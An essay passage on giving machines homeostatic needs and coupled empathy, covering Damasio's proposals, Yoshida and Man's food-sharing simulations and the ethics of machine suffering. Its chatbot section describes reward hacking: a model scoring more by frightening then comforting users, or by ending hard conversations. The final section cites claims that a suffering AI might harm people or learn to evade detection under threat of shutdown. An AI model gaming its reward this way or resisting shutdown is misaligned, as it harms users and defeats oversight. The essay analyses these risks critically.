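Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, wants to build machines on this principle. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) complain that researchers judge a machine's intelligence by whether it achieves goals, without asking whose goals they are. A machine that had to keep itself intact would have a goal of its own and could judge its actions by their effect on its condition. Man and Damasio would build it from the flexible materials used in soft robotics and expect it to have equivalents of feeling. Nerdist quotes their conclusion that such robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even without full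 inner experience.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that an AI needs both vulnerability and empathy to avoid behaving like a sociopath, because a machine that protects itself may not protect anyone else. Damasio, one of the team, says an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Crable explains how this might work in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university. The AI would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them balanced. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it.

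Designers still have to decide which actions upset the balance. If they decide that lying to a user lowers the "health" score, they have created an ordinary penalty for lying and given it a biological name. The idea adds something new only if the variable affects whether the machine keeps working, as battery charge does, and lying does not affect battery charge.

### Having sensors and having needs

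Adding a camera or a robot arm to a language model would not give it needs. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is perceiving and acting on the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own internal state. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models control physical arms, which Kadambi and colleagues count as external embodiment. They found no multimodal language model with internal embodiment in the biological sense.

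They think this absence helps explain some of the models' mistakes. When they showed a model a dozen dots marking the joints of a human body, it called the picture a constellation. Newer models recognised the figure when it was upright, but tilting it by 20 degrees still confused them. The newer models had no needs either, so the older model's mistake is weak evidence that a lack of needs causes such errors.

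Kadambi and colleagues propose testing models in simulations where they must keep their energy or temperature stable, by resting or seeking food, even when this conflicts with their task. Such needs might be useful for a robot exploring a planet. In a crisis service, they would give chatbots a human weakness they now lack, because a counsellor with needs can be too tired to listen.

Engineers have already built robots with some parts of bodily empathy. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* describes Kismet, which responded to people with suitable postures, facial expressions and tones of voice, and Leonardo, which learned from a person's speech to treat a Cookie Monster toy as bad and a Big Bird toy as good. Angelica Lim, who co-wrote the review, had earlier built a basic "feeling" robot with Hiroshi Okuno. It had physical states of its own and learned from caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted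 it.

Lim and Okuno's robot also had an artificial insula, named after the brain region that responds to pain. The review explains the idea with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers could connect the low-battery signal directly to a red warning light. Or they could send both "low battery" and "stuck under the sofa" to a central unit that classes each as bad, turns on the light and slows the motor to save power. The second design has something like a general state of distress. According to the review, a list of bad states and preset reactions would presumably still fall short of feeling. The review reports no case of these robots helping a person in danger.

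### Two agents and one supply of food

Simulations have tested whether having needs leads an agent to help others. Yoshida and Man took the idea for *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) from experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh to a neighbour that had none. They extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

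In the simplest version, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step the first agent either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes its partner's energy high. If an agent with high energy doesn't get the food, its energy has a 10% chance of becoming low. The simulation restarts if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

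Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95 for high energy, or about 0.05, and at −ln 0.05 for low energy, or about 3.00. In some versions they also coupled the first agent to its partner by adding half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

When the first agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, the combined drive is 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55. If the agent eats, nothing changes and the reward is zero. If it passes the food and its own energy stays high, the drive falls to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08. With β set to 1, the reward is 1.55 − 0.08 = 1.47. If its own energy drops, which happens one time in ten, the drive rises to about 3.02 and the reward is −1.47. On average, passing earns 0.9 × 1.47 − 0.1 × 1.47 ≈ 1.18, which is more than the agent gets by eating.

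An agent without the coupling gains nothing from its partner's recovery. Passing food only exposes it to a 10% risk of hunger, an average loss of about 0.29, so it does better to eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving.

Yoshida and Man trained agents under four conditions:

| Condition | Sees partner's energy | Partner's drive affects reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
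| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner was low |

The pattern was similar when the agents had to carry food along a corridor and when both could move around a field. In the field, an agent that ran too low on energy or had an accident could not move until the other fed it. Either agent might need rescuing, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help.

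Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found much the same with a different kind of agent, which plans by predicting its own internal state. Seeing the partner's state made no difference without coupling, and coupled agents stopped helping when Sanyal turned the coupling off. In a one-step version, the agent switched from eating food to passing it only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. Coupling didn't guarantee a rescue when the agents used up energy faster. An agent that helps because it shares another's need may still attend to its own need first, and the two needs are most likely to conflict in an emergency.

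### What the coupling shows

These results support Hume less than they seem to. An agent that knows about another's hunger but has no stake in it does nothing, but Yoshida and Man decided which agents would have a stake. Their earlier paper calls the coupling a "hypothetical" term in the reward function, and they worked out in advance that an agent rewarded only for its own state should always eat. The agents with "cognitive empathy" therefore had no reason to help, however well they understood their partner. Since only the other agents were rewarded for helping, the difference in behavior is unsurprising.

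The simulations count against one version of the argument about bodies. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that vulnerability and mortality can lead to care for others. The uncoupled agents were vulnerable in the sense Yoshida and Man intended, but they let their partners starve. Yoshida and Man conclude that an agent needs some motivation beyond its own homeostasis to help others. More complex agents might develop that motivation by themselves, as social animals have, but these did not.

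The formula also shows that the helper doesn't need a body-like need of its own. Yoshida and Man never tested an agent with the first term removed, so that D = 0.5 × D_partner, but its reward is easy to calculate. It would earn an average of 1.47 for feeding a hungry partner, compared with 1.18 for the agent that also has its own need. Over a longer run it would sometimes have to eat, because its own starvation ends the simulation, but it would do so only to keep its partner fed.

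The stake also doesn't have to be active when the agent helps. Yoshida and Man's agents used reward only to learn. In the tests after training, the affective agent kept passing food even though it received no information about its partner's hunger and so can't have been troubled by it in any sense. It resembles the volunteer who asks about suicide because she was trained to. Sanyal's agents are closer to a worried friend, since the partner's state affects their planning at the time.

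Another experiment by Yoshida and Man resembles Smith's account of sympathy. They hid the partner's energy and showed the first agent only an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on that energy. The first agent learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then used this to infer its partner's energy from its partner's expressions. In the corridor, coupled agents that learned this way kept themselves and their partners alive for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that read their partner's state without coupling.

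The method works because both simulated agents express their internal states in the same way. A robot that learned what its own low battery looks like could not use that to read a person's face. Yoshida and Man didn't compare the method with learning from labelled examples, so we can't tell whether an agent needs its own states to read another's. Even with an untrained, random decoder, coupled agents survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps in the corridor, and Yoshida and Man cannot yet explain why.

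### Rewarding a chatbot for its users' welfare

If having a stake in another's state is enough, developers could give a language model such a stake by rewarding it when users fare better. The reward would have the same form as the coupled agent's, with the user as the partner. Current training usually rewards replies that raters prefer, regardless of what later happens to the user.

The simulator tracks the partner's exact energy level, while a developer would have to estimate a user's welfare from ratings, mood reports or return visits. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) warns of poorly specified objectives and of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward. A model rewarded for cheerful mood reports might learn to reassure people who ought to be worried. Inzlicht and colleagues also fear that unconditional support could make people self-centred, which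 a satisfaction score would not reveal.

Small details of the formula matter. Suppose a user's distress, on a ten-point scale, rises from 4 to 7 during a conversation and then falls to 3. Yoshida and Man's rule gives the model −3 and then +4, a total of 1, the same as for bringing the user straight from 4 to 3. If a developer counted only the improvements, the model would get 4 points for the first route and 1 for the direct one, so it could score more by frightening people and then comforting them.

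Silence is also hard to score, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, lost patience or died. The most serious failures could leave no rating at all. A chatbot rewarded for reducing the distress it detects could do well by ending difficult conversations or steering people away from the subject, much as personal distress leads some people to hang up. The simulated agents could not escape their partner's distress in this way, because the coupling applied wherever they went.

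These problems call for better measures, such as following up with users weeks later or having clinicians review what happened. Giving the model a body would not solve them, since the developer would still have to connect the model's needs to the user's welfare.

### A machine that could be wronged

If researchers built a machine that suffered, they might wrong it. Metzinger (2013) calls this the problem of artificial suffering and asks how to avoid creating conscious sufferers, on purpose or by accident. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* compares making an authentically empathetic robot to inflicting pain on it, and asks whether the benefit could justify the harm. A popular chatbot that really shared its users' despair would suffer a great deal, because it has so many users.

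It would also be hard to find out whether this was happening. Novelli, in *Psychopathic Killer Robots!*, points out that many moral theories would give a machine moral standing if it had conscious experiences, though nobody can observe another being's experiences directly. He proposes relying on evidence from behaviour. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), by contrast, calls the barrier to verifying consciousness in artificial systems "total". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) accepts that AI systems need electricity and maintenance, but assumes that they have no welfare that depends on meeting those needs. It adds that they may still behave as though they had welfare, and that users may respond emotionally. People could therefore give unneeded sympathy to a machine built to act hurt, or fail to believe one that was really hurt.

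A suffering machine might be dangerous too. According to *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, a machine driven to reduce its pain would in effect have a survival instinct, and might try to get rid of whatever caused the pain, including the people who came to it for empathy. Crable adds that threatening an AI with shutdown could teach it to avoid detection.

The simulated agents helped without anyone supposing that they felt anything, so there seems little reason to take these risks just to get helpful behaviour. There is a better reason if, as Perry argues, people need someone who actually cares about them, because an unfeeling machine can't provide that. But if the listener really suffered whenever people described their despair, those who already feel like a burden might have another reason to hide it.
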